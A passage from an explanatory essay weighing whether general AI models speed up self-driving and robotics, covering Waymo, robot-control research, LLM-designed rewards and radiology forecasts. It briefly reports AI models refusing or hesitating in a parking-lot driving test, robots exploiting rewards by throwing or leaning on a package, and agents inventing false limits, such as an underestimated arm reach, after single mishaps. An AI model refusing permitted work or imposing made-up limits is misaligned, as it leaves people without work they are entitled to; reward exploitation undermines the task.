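The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" models and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a technique called distillation. A student drives the car, and separate software checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Other students simulate traffic or search driving logs for mistakes. Gemini could therefore improve the driving indirectly, for example by helping to find a dangerous situation that engineers then add to the training data. Waymo's simulator, the Waymo World Model, also draws on advances in video generation.

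Waymo's account does not show how much the VLM contributes. It gives no crash rate or remote-assistance rate with the VLM switched off, and no figure for how often the VLM changes the car's route. It is also unclear how much of the teacher model's general knowledge the student model retains. The phrase "trained using Gemini" could mean that the VLM started from Gemini's weights, which would be literal weight transfer, or that Gemini produced or labelled training examples.

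The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that the contribution was limited. In an example from Vanhoucke's talk, a VLM identifies the emergency workers in a photograph of an overturned car and advises the driver to slow down and consider another route. A model that can do this should usually recognise a closed construction zone. Yet Waymo's cars kept entering them more than two years after the company had announced that it was combining VLMs with its driving models. Perhaps the smaller onboard model had lost the relevant knowledge, or its warning came too late at freeway speed, or the decoder gave the warning too little weight. Nobody publishes how many roadworks and fires the cars handled correctly because of the VLM, so the failures alone could make the contribution look smaller than it was.

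Waymo could settle whether Gemini helps its driving model by running two otherwise identical versions, one with Gemini and one without, through the same simulated scenes. It probably has these results already.

Waymo's Gemini assistant talks to passengers and does not drive the car, so it has no bearing on whether language models have changed self-driving.

### EMMA

In 2024 Waymo researchers tried using a general model for nearly the whole driving task, instead of designing a separate module for each step from seeing to planning. Their research model, EMMA, was based on Gemini. It received camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left", and a text description of the car's recent movement. It produced waypoints, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds.

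EMMA did well on nuScenes and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, two collections of recorded drives that researchers use to compare models. But these tests only measure how closely a model's planned path matches the recorded one. The recording doesn't change in response to the model's choices, so the tests can't show whether a small error would grow into a larger one on a real road. EMMA also did not use lidar or radar, could process only a few images at a time, and needed a lot of computation.

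Waymo's current design keeps a general vision-language model (VLM) but gives it a smaller role, alongside a fast encoder that uses every sensor. The system also produces explicit lists of objects that other software can check. Waymo argues that this design is safer to validate than a purely end-to-end model. EMMA showed that a VLM could learn to plan routes through recorded traffic, but its limits help explain why Waymo did not rely on a VLM alone.

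### Do driving VLMs look at the road?

High scores on questions about driving are weaker evidence than they seem. *Are VLMs Ready* (Xie 2025) reports that DriveLM-Agent, a VLM trained to answer such questions, still got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions about its surroundings right when researchers removed the images. One answer was correct much more often than the others in the data set, and the model had learned to give it. If "going ahead" is the right answer to nine questions in ten, a model that always gives that answer will score 90% without any images.

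This ablation removes vision, not language pretraining, so it can't show how much the pretraining helps. It does show that some published results are poor evidence of weight transfer, because a model can explain a driving decision fluently without basing it on the scene. A car with that weakness would be most dangerous in unusual situations, where the usual answer is wrong.

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, 2025) tested models' knowledge of traffic rules with questions from US state driving manuals and pictures of signs and intersections. Models often had trouble working out who has the right of way. The paper also reports that what models learn from this material carries over to tasks with real driving scenes. This gives some support to the idea that written rules can help a machine drive, though passing a written test is still far from being able to drive.

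### Astra in a parking lot

In September 2026, DrivingBench, an independent project by three researchers, tested whether general-purpose models could control a car directly. The researchers connected each model to a 2022 Toyota Corolla and asked it to follow a course of traffic cones in an empty parking lot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way at best, Grok 4.6 got 11%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 6%.

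The models could call three tools. One returned a camera image with the car's speed and steering angle, the second set the direction, steering, speed and duration of the next movement, and the third stopped the car. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, turned the commands into steering, acceleration and braking. Throughout, a person sat ready to brake.

The jump from Sol to Astra matches the one on robot arms, which suggests that the same improvement in spatial skill helped with a very different machine. But each model had only a few attempts on one course. Nothing except the car moved, so the test left out most of what makes driving hard.

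Astra averaged about 1.5 kilometres an hour, slower than walking pace. It paused every five or six seconds to look at the scene, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT-6 Astra guida una Toyota Corolla vera, prima IA generalista*. A car in city traffic at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres in five seconds. The drive cost more than 50 euros per kilometre. Aditya Ramabadran, one of the researchers, said using a general language model for real driving is not at all practical today.

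Astra also raised safety concerns about driving, even though the lot was empty and the speed limit very low, so the researchers told the models the test was a simulation. When models inferred from the camera images that the car was real, some hesitated and some refused to continue.

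## Do image and video generators help robots and cars?

The narrow view covers image generators as well as language models, and the evidence about the two is largely separate. An image generator has learned what scenes look like, and a video generator has also learned how they tend to change over time. Nobody designed either to control a robot or car, but roboticists have reused both their training method and their weights, and Waymo uses generated scenes to prepare its driving software for rare events.

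### From noise to movement

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) applied the diffusion procedure of image generators to robots. In place of a noisy picture, the network receives a short sequence of random movements, together with the current camera images, and cleans up the sequence step by step. *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024), which used the method on a robot that also chooses where to look from, gives each step as

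Aᵏ⁻¹ = α · (Aᵏ − γ · ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + z)

Here Aᵏ is the sequence with k denoising steps left, O is what the robot observes, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the sequence. The factors α and γ set the size of the correction, and z is a small amount of new noise. The robot carries out part of the finished sequence, then observes again and generates a new one. On 15 tasks from four benchmarks, Diffusion Policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9%.

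The method suits robots because many tasks have several good solutions. Suppose a robot arm has to pass a vase, and the operator went 10 cm to the left of it in half of the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the other half. A network that minimises its average squared error will learn the mean of the two routes, which runs straight into the vase. A generator should produce one route or the other, just as an image generator should respond to a request for a dog with one particular dog rather than a blur of all dogs.

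π0 and many newer robot models use flow matching, which mixes a demonstrated movement x₀ with noise x₁ along a straight line:

x_τ = τ · x₁ + (1 − τ) · x₀

The network learns to estimate x₁ − x₀, the direction from the movement to the noise. In use, the controller starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until τ = 0. The table follows the vase example for a perfectly trained network, with four equal steps, noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a random start 5 cm to the right:

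| Noise left (τ) | Position, cm to the right | Network's best guess of the destination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 10.0 | |

At first both routes are equally likely, so the best guess is their average, which is where the vase stands. As the noise shrinks, a position slightly to the right becomes stronger evidence for the right-hand route, and the movement settles on that route. A start 5 cm to the left would have ended 10 cm to the left.

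Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026) report that their flow-matching model, W2A, had a success rate of 95.9% on the LIBERO kitchen tasks, compared with 72.4% for Diffusion Policy. Neither model had robot data from other sources. On a real arm, with 30 attempts per task, W2A folded a towel 77% of the time and plugged in a USB connector 50% of the time, compared with 23% and 0% for Diffusion Policy. W2A also learned during training to imitate the internal features of a video generator, so the improvement can't be credited to flow matching alone. The robot runs without the generator, which makes W2A about 21 times as fast as a typical model that keeps one.

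Step-by-step denoising may also matter less than its popularity suggests. *GenPA* (2026) turns an image generator into a robot controller that computes movements by direct regression instead of repeated denoising, and reports strong control. Regression tends to average the demonstrations, which can steer a robot into a vase when some pass it on the left and others on the right. It therefore probably works well where the demonstrations mostly agree, or where the camera image already settles which route to take. In those cases, the image generator's trained weights would be more useful to the robot than its denoising method.

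### From video generator to robot controller

A *world model* predicts how a scene will change after a given action, often by generating video. Researchers build a *world action model* (WAM) by training a video predictor to choose actions as well. Video shows things that captions leave out, such as how a towel sags when someone lifts one corner. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between VLAs and video models. A VLA gets its knowledge of language and the meaning of objects from its VLM, but robot actions are its only training signal about physics. A video model learns how scenes develop, but it isn't trained to follow instructions or reason in words.

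Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, explain the conversion in detail. Their main model, OpenWAM-α, came about roughly as follows:

1. The researchers started with Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion weights that anyone can download. Its encoder compresses camera frames into a smaller set of numbers.
2. They attached a second network, with about 1 billion weights, to produce movements. The two networks can read each other's internal features at every layer.
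3. They trained both networks on about 6,400 hours of robot recordings and first-person video of people at work. In each example they added noise to the future frames and to the movements, and the networks learned to remove it. The human videos contain no robot commands, so they trained only the video network.
4. In use, the current camera image stays fixed while the future frames and the movements emerge from noise together, in ten steps that take about 170 milliseconds. The robot carries out the movements, and the software never turns the predicted frames into visible pictures.

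The movement network uses the video network's features. In a test without them, its success rate on the two-armed RoboTwin tasks fell from about 92% to 87%.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the generator's weights matter by training the same network from Wan2.2's weights and from random ones. With one version of the training method, success on LIBERO was 97.5% with the pretrained weights and 71.2% without them. With another, it was 97.7% and 84.4%. These gains of 26 and 13 points are similar to those from VLMs, or somewhat smaller. *TAPESTRY* (2026) found a larger difference. A version trained from scratch succeeded 13% of the time, while one that started from a video model and learned to predict video and movements jointly succeeded 78% of the time.

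Better video generators also seem to make better robot controllers. Wang and colleagues built WAMs from four generators with 1.3 to 14 billion weights, and success rose with each increase in size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had found no such consistent pattern for VLMs. The evidence is thin, because the four generators also differed in architecture and training data, and the largest beat a model about a third of its size by only 1.4 points.

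### More video

*ZimaBlue* (2026) tested how far additional video can take a WAM. Its developers gave a real robot tasks that were absent from its training data and repeated the test with different amounts of training:

| Training data | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| About 300 hours from the target robot | 36.1% |
| The same plus other robots, 6,000 hours | 46.1% |
| The same plus 60,000 hours of video | 66.9% |
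| The same plus 120,000 hours of video | 77.8% |

This result matters for the data gap because 120,000 hours is nearly 14 years, while the largest robot data set Goldberg knew of held about one year. An ordinary VLA can't easily learn from video that lacks motor commands, but a WAM can, by predicting the next frames.

The extra video showed people and robots handling things, so the gain is not evidence that a generator trained on general web clips has already learned what a robot needs. The developers argue that it hasn't, because generic generators are trained to make pictures that look right, often process a whole clip at once although a robot can only see the past, and learn partly from animation, special effects and edited cuts. If the developers are right, robots benefit from the video-generation method and from new data suited to robots, and somewhat less from the weights of existing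 generators. The study also had no VLM trained on comparable data, so it can't show that video is the better starting point.

### Video model or VLM?

Several groups compared the two starting points in 2026. The results vary a good deal:

| Comparison | Test | Starting from a VLM | Starting from a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Simulated humanoid with dexterous hands | 43.8% | 45.4% (video) |
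| Yu and colleagues | LIBERO-Plus | 81.1% | 80.0% (image) |
| Yu and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0 | 89.8% | 93.1% (image) |
| Wang and colleagues, no earlier robot training | LIBERO-Plus | 74.1% | 51.5% (video) |
| Wang and colleagues, π0.5 against OpenWAM-α | Six tasks on a real arm | 55.0% | 82.5% (video) |

The first row comes from *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which matched the conditions most carefully. Both models predicted the same wrist and fingertip movements, learned from the same robot data, and had the same number of training updates. As the amount of first-person human video increased from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the WAM. With 240 attempts per model, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the WAM's lead could easily be luck. The WAM also started from a much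 bigger model, with 14 billion weights against 4 billion for the VLA's VLM. A WAM built on a video model with 5 billion weights gained much less from the human video, while a VLA built on a VLM with 8 billion weights gained about as much as the one with 4 billion.

Yu and colleagues approached the question differently. Comparisons between VLAs and WAMs usually mix up two things, the weights a model starts from and whether it learns to predict the future. Their training objective works with either kind of starting weights:

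L = L_action + λ · L_future

The first term measures errors in the movements, and the second measures errors in predicting the scene a moment later. Adding the second term to a VLM raised its success on LIBERO-Plus from 77.0% to 81.1%. With this term, the VLM and an image generator performed about equally on that benchmark, and the generators did slightly better on RoboTwin. Some of the apparent advantage of video models may therefore come from being trained to predict what happens next, which a VLM can be trained to do too. The researchers caution that their models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

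In their own results, Wang and colleagues see WAMs doing better under conditions that resemble their training and VLAs doing better in unfamiliar ones. The last row of the table only partly fits this pattern. OpenWAM-α also beat π0.5 on 18 two-armed tasks on real robots, 24% to 13%, and on most tests with a dexterous-handed robot whose arms and fingers were both absent from OpenWAM-α's earlier training. At least on the single arm, where each model had 120 attempts, the difference is too large to be chance. But the two models had learned from different data, so the result is better evidence about the two finished systems than about video versus language.

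Equal performance by video models and VLMs would not support the narrow view, since both bring knowledge from outside robotics. The choice between them may also affect how a robot behaves even when its success rate stays the same. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that WAMs often made more progress with the right object and disturbed other objects less, but it studied only simulations and could not establish that predicting the future was the cause.

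### Generated roads

Video generators can also supply robots with training data that no operator had to record. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes how researchers generate a video of a task and then extract movements from it, either by tracking the gripper or by using a model that infers the movement between one frame and the next.

The most prominent example in driving is the Waymo World Model of February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar readings along with camera images, since ordinary videos contain no lidar. According to the company, most driving simulators learn only from recorded driving. Such simulators have little data relevant to events that no car in the fleet has encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado,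 a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant.

Engineers can control these scenes in three ways. They can change how the Waymo car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. They can rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users. And they can ask in words for a different time of day or different weather. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

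This is weight transfer from video generation to self-driving, and Waymo clearly found it worth building. To find out whether it makes the cars drive better, Waymo could train two copies of its driving software that differ only in whether their practice included generated scenes, then test both on recordings of rare events that neither had seen and on staged versions at a closed track. It could also check whether the failure rate in generated construction zones predicts the failure rate in real ones. Waymo's announcement presents example scenes but no results from either kind of test.

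On public roads, a convincing test would take a lot of driving. The number of encounters that each version needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of encounters that the two versions mishandle. Suppose, with invented figures, that generated scenes cut this share from 10% to 5% for a kind of construction zone that turns up once every 100,000 miles. Each version would then need about 430 encounters, or 43 million miles. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could finish the test in about eight months. It could never do the same for elephants. For the strangest scenes, which are the ones where a general world model should add most, tests on staged or recorded events are probably the best available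 evidence.

The construction-zone incidents of 2026 came after the announcement, but they are only weak evidence against the model, since outsiders don't know which scenes Waymo had generated by then or how it used them.

### When the video is wrong

The main objection to using video generators for robots and cars is that a video can look right without obeying physics. A generator learns to produce clips that resemble its training clips. Viewers can accept a clip in which a cup passes through the edge of a shelf or a car stops too quickly on ice. A robot that copied the motion in the cup clip would hit the shelf and drop the cup.

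The objection is less serious for robot controllers, because most of them don't depend on finished pictures. The model described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) does generate video along with its movements, but it replaces the predicted frames with real camera images as they arrive, so errors have little time to grow. Wang and colleagues tried generating the predicted video ahead of the movements, but this gave no improvement. In *Foresight Without Seeing*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the movement network a video model's internal features for future moments, without generating the frames. They also trained those features to emphasise changes that come from handling objects. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 53.6% to 76.7%, and a faster version took 89 milliseconds per decision, compared with 556 for the earlier model.

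Generating images may be unnecessary even in training. *DiT4DiT* (2026) compared video generation with two other training objectives and found it highly effective. Yu and colleagues then trained two existing WAMs to predict compact features of the future instead of images. On LIBERO-Plus, one model's score rose from 55.3% to 64.5% and the other's from 65.3% to 80.0%. The first model improved slightly, to 58.6%, even when the features came from a network with random weights. Robots evidently benefit from learning to predict the future, whether or not they can generate accurate images of it.

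Measured failures of WAMs have so far been mostly failures of vision. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 97% of attempts under changed lighting, but only 34% with a moved camera and 40% with noisy images. π0.5 scored 78% with a moved camera and 89% with noisy images. Wang and colleagues blame the prediction of pixels over several frames, and point out that a WAM that predicts more abstract features did much better. But this can be only part of the explanation, because when Yu and colleagues removed pixel prediction from a similar model and kept its video-trained weights, its score with a moved camera rose only from 24% to 25%. Wang and colleagues also give a simpler cause. Their training data contained few camera positions for single-armed robots.

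The objection applies more directly to contact between objects, and results there are poor. On one pair of real arms, OpenWAM-α stacked bowls on every attempt but never inserted a charger. π0.5, a VLA, never inserted it either, so on this task video training did not solve a problem that VLAs also have. Yuan and colleagues found that more human video steadily improved predictions of where the wrist should go, but not of how the wrist should turn or what the fingertips should do. They suspect the causes are errors in tracking human hands and differences between human and robot hands. The pattern also fits Brooks's argument that video leaves out touch.

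Wrong physics matters more in a simulator, because the software learns from how the scene responds to its actions. A car braking from 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 49 metres on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2. Waymo's example scene of the Golden Gate Bridge under light snow could look equally real with either distance. The company does not explain in its announcement whether the generator or a conventional physics model determines how far the car slides. Errors in that distance would do little harm if engineers use the scenes mainly to check whether the car detects an elephant, but software that practises braking in them could learn to brake at the wrong moment.

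## Can language models speed up robotics by doing the engineering?

General-purpose models are too slow to control most robot joints in real time, but they don't need to if they can write the software that does. A language model might take a minute to write a short program that sends new commands to a motor 83 times a second. It can also write a reward function, which scores how well a robot is doing during training. How much this helps depends on how much of a roboticist's work is writing such code.

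### Project Fetch

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested this with a robot dog and eight of its own researchers and engineers who were new to robotics. The company randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had one day to connect laptops to the robot's camera and lidar, write a program to steer it, track its position, detect a beach ball and finally make the robot fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

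Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed some incorrect claims it found online, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave the team a hint. Once it had a video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the Claude team, which spent some of its time on side projects.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

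| | Time for the four tasks that both teams had finished | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, but it could not fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball, but the robot then knocked the ball towards the start with too little control. The volunteers' programs had failed at this too, although people could do it by steering the robot themselves. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked.

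The evidence comes from a company that sells Claude, which tested two small teams for one day. All the participants used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed the second team more than it would slow other people. The later comparison is between a model and beginners, whereas an experienced roboticist might connect to a familiar robot in minutes. The robot could already walk, so none of the tasks required writing low-level motor control. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude improved because of general scaling, not a concerted effort to improve its robotics skills. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, the improvement is what we would expect if progress in language models carries over to robotics.

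### Writing a controller or training one

Berman and colleagues did test low-level control. In one set of simulated experiments, the models wrote Python controllers, which are functions that turn sensor readings into motor commands. In another, they trained a neural network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot tries out movements and a training program makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The program maximises the expected value of

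r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ makes later rewards count for less. At the default setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The language model chose the reward function, the network and the training schedule.

On simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better with a Python controller. The main exception was a pinball game invented for the study. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent network for it, although it did relatively poorly with the other methods. On the four-legged Go2, controllers written by three of the Claude models kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. But Opus 4.6 never got the robot to stand up when it might start out lying on its back.

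Reinforcement learning is probably harder for the models because mistakes take longer to find. A faulty controller fails within seconds, but a faulty reward may show up only after a long training run. The models also had tight limits: four hours for a legged robot, a small network and, by default, at most 32 parallel copies of the simulation, when robotics researchers often use thousands. The results may therefore understate what the same models could do with more computing power.

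### Rewards

Engineers usually write reward functions by hand and adjust them through trial and error. In 2023, a system called Eureka used GPT-4 for this. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, software trained a simulated robot with each, and GPT-4 then revised the best one using statistics from the training. Eureka's reward functions matched those of human experts in 83% of 29 environments, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), but each one needed its own training run.

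Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar system with GPT-5, which also watches videos of the trained robots to find out what went wrong. The work was led from Meta, so it is independent of the model's developer. The baseline was the set of reward functions that came with the benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Success on 12 tabletop tasks | Success on 4 humanoid tasks |
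|---|---|---|
| People who designed the benchmarks | 74% | 8% |
| Eureka, using GPT-5 | 87% | slightly above 42% |
| GPT-5 with video feedback | 90% | 42% |

The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it could try 20 rewards for each tabletop task and 40 for each humanoid task, while the human-written rewards were fixed. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 100% with eight candidates per round to 20% with one. All of these robots were simulated.

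A robot can also earn a high reward in the wrong way. In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target, but with Eureka's reward it threw the package. With an early reward from the newer system, it leaned its torso against the package. GPT-5 detected this in the video and changed the code so that moving the package counted only while both hands touched it. The success rates in the table don't measure these differences, which would matter a lot in a warehouse.

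A reward can also be too cautious. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an example that Claude wrote to teach a humanoid to walk. Leaving out most of the penalties, the reward at each step is

3.5 · tanh(v) · u · h + 1.0 · u + 0.8 · h + 0.5 · z

where v is forward speed and u, h and z score how upright the robot is, whether it faces the right way, and its height. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3. If it stumbles forward at v = 0.3, with u and h at 0.5, it earns only about 1.7, and it risks losing 8 points if it falls. It may therefore learn to stand still before it ever discovers how to walk.

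*MAPL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that rewards written by language models still need repeated revision and a lot of manual tuning. Some researchers give the model a smaller job. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 proposed only the form of the rules, and the numbers came from recordings of expert movement. The agent in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) found reward terms in public code and adjusted them. This saves an engineer time, but it relies on work that roboticists have already done.

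### Simulations that agents build and correct

An agent can test thousands of ideas in simulation without wearing out a robot, provided that the simulation is accurate enough. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, tried this at Amazon and two universities:

1. A coding agent receives a photograph of the workspace and builds a rough simulation of it.
2. It invents tasks for itself, finds out which ones its robot software can't do, and improves the software.
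3. It runs the software once on the real robot.
4. If the real run and the simulated one differ in an important way, it corrects the simulation.
5. It tries several repairs in the corrected simulation, picks one, and returns to the robot.

After ten minutes of robot time per task, the software succeeded in 26 of 30 trials at jobs such as folding a towel, scanning a barcode and handling a plate. The best competing method succeeded in three. The agents had no demonstrations, and their simulation of the towel was crude. A rough simulation can apparently help when a few real trials show where it is wrong.

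Without those trials, the results can be very poor. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), coding agents designed small robots from standard parts, plus one 3D-printed part, to cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope and a seesaw. Fifteen designs passed in a simulator built from public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped and joints came apart. Claude Opus 5.5 then requested measurements, one of which showed that a friction pin held only 4.5 newton-millimetres instead of the assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of real runs with their simulations.

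Of the designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66% also worked in reality. On the two easier levels the share was 73%, rising to 93% after agents watched videos of their failures and redesigned the robots. The agents evidently knew a lot about machines already, since they solved 98% of the easiest tasks in simulation, while automated search with the same parts and the same number of simulations solved none. But people assembled every robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates designs that exist only in simulation, designs that someone has built, and machines that physically redesign themselves. RoboBuilder provides evidence of the first two.

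### Running the experiments

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents ran whole research projects on real robot arms. They read papers, changed the training code, tested the result and tried again. All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Using eight robots in parallel instead of one cut the time needed for this task from about five hours to two, but raised the total from about five robot-hours to 16.

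The researchers report 99% success on several precise tasks, including cutting a zip tie, but their measure allows eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 40 to 45% of individual tries would reach the same figure. People also had to help set up the safety limits, the check for success and the procedure for resetting the scene.

An agent's success rate may rise over a day because the agent has learned something, or just because it has had more attempts. To distinguish between the two, *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one long session with the best of three short sessions that together took the same time. Averaged over five sets of simulated tasks, the long session was better by 15 to 32 percentage points for four of the five language models and by 3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The short sessions often ended before the slower models had succeeded once.

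On four of the five sets, models with higher scores on a general index of AI ability generally wrote better robot software. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash have the same index score, but DeepSeek did better on the hardest set (23% against 18%) even though it can't view images and Gemini can. DeepSeek used other software to find objects and measure depth. This suggests that skill at programming and using tools can carry over to robots even without good vision.

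In some runs, an agent fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on successful attempts by its own programs. On the LIBERO kitchen tasks, the VLA and the programs both succeeded 94% of the time. On the hardest set, the VLA scored 47% and the programs 68%, mainly because the VLA had fewer successful attempts to learn from. But the VLA was much more robust when someone moved the camera, succeeding 69% of the time compared with 9% for the programs.

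Claude Fable 5.1 did best on real arms, scoring 70% over five tasks after up to 12 hours of practice on each. Practice results overstated how well the agents' programs worked, because the agents reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult starting positions. In six cases a program succeeded ten times in a row during practice, but only one of the six then succeeded in all ten test scenes. Many failures came from rules the agents had made up after a single mishap. Fable 5.1, for instance, decided that the arm could reach only 49 cm, although tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 56 cm.

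### The "leapfrog" argument

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, an essay published in August 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls progress in robotics only "weakly coupled" to progress in the best general models. Robotics companies mostly train on their own data and attach their action modules to small vision-language models (VLMs), which already recognise objects well enough. A better language model therefore rarely produces a better robot. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of nine VLMs supports this.

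ameliakmichael, in *how frontier ai models could leapfrog*, the full version of the essay, argues that the coupling could suddenly become much stronger. A sufficiently capable model might control robots itself, or it might help researchers in three ways: building far more realistic simulations, extracting movements from existing video, and inventing better training methods. Any of these could reduce the need for teleoperation. A forecast based on how fast companies collect such data would then be too slow.

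The essay claimed that new models have little effect on robotics. GPT-6 Astra came out a few weeks later, and its results on robot arms have made that claim look dated, at least for direct control. The evidence on simulation supports a weaker version of the argument. SimEX and RoboBuilder both reduced the number of physical trials, but neither worked well without any. Wang and colleagues also had an agent teach a robot hand with 22 joints to type on a number pad at five keys a second. The training took two and a half hours on the physical hand, and an accurate simulation of the hand later proved hard to build.

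ameliakmichael accepts that robots may simply need more real-world data, and considers it possible evidence for this that coding agents haven't yet dramatically sped up robotics. The essay also allows that ordinary VLA training might succeed first, which would make the new route largely irrelevant.

### Work that code can't replace

If programming takes up a share f of a project and a language model makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes

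1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Take s = 19, the speed-up over the Claude team in Project Fetch. If programming is half the work, the project goes about 1.9 times as fast, and even instant programming could only double its speed. If programming is 80% of the work, the project goes about four times as fast. Nobody has measured f for robotics as a whole, and it can change. An agent that replaces physical trials with simulated ones turns some of the remaining work into programming, which is why the essay puts so much weight on simulation.

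Building and repairing robots remains slow. The 135 robots in RoboBuilder took an estimated 240 hours to assemble, repair and test by hand, or nearly two hours each, while the agents ran more than 16,000 simulations. In the SEAR experiments, practice wore through the gripper pads. The agents can also cause delays. In ENPIRE, the robots often stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond, so faster models would have saved time.

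Safety testing is harder to shorten. During Project Fetch, the Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off in time. A company that sells household robots would need much better evidence that its software avoids such mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, the company would need to run its robots for about 300,000 hours without an injury, or 125 days with 100 robots running around the clock. Simulations can find many faults before that test begins, but the 15 RoboBuilder designs that all failed on the real course are a good reason not to skip the real test. And if an agent rewrites the software every day, most of those hours will have been spent testing a version the robots no longer run.

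## What happened in medicine, weather forecasting and biology?

The narrow view is a claim about applied AI in general, so it can also be tested in fields without robots. Radiology, weather forecasting and protein research have all adopted deep learning since 2012, with very different results.

### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic notes that he also said it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

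Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice has turned out to be poor. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its number of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. Official projections show employment in the field growing by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

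This happened even though hospitals had many AI tools to choose from. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval were for radiology. Radiologists use AI to find urgent scans, improve images and help summarise reports, but they still make the diagnoses, examine patients and write the reports. In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton concedes that he focused too narrowly on image analysis.

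Demand for imaging also grew. In Britain it rose by 8% in 2024, while the number of radiologists rose by 4.7%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. Each radiologist therefore had about 3% more work, and software that made them all 3% faster would only have stopped the backlog from growing faster. Employment is thus a poor test of either view, and a better one is how well software reads scans.

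Hinton's failed prediction is weak evidence about language models, because he was talking about networks trained on medical images. His five-year deadline also passed in 2021, before any general-purpose chatbot could process a scan.

### General models, specialists and radiologists

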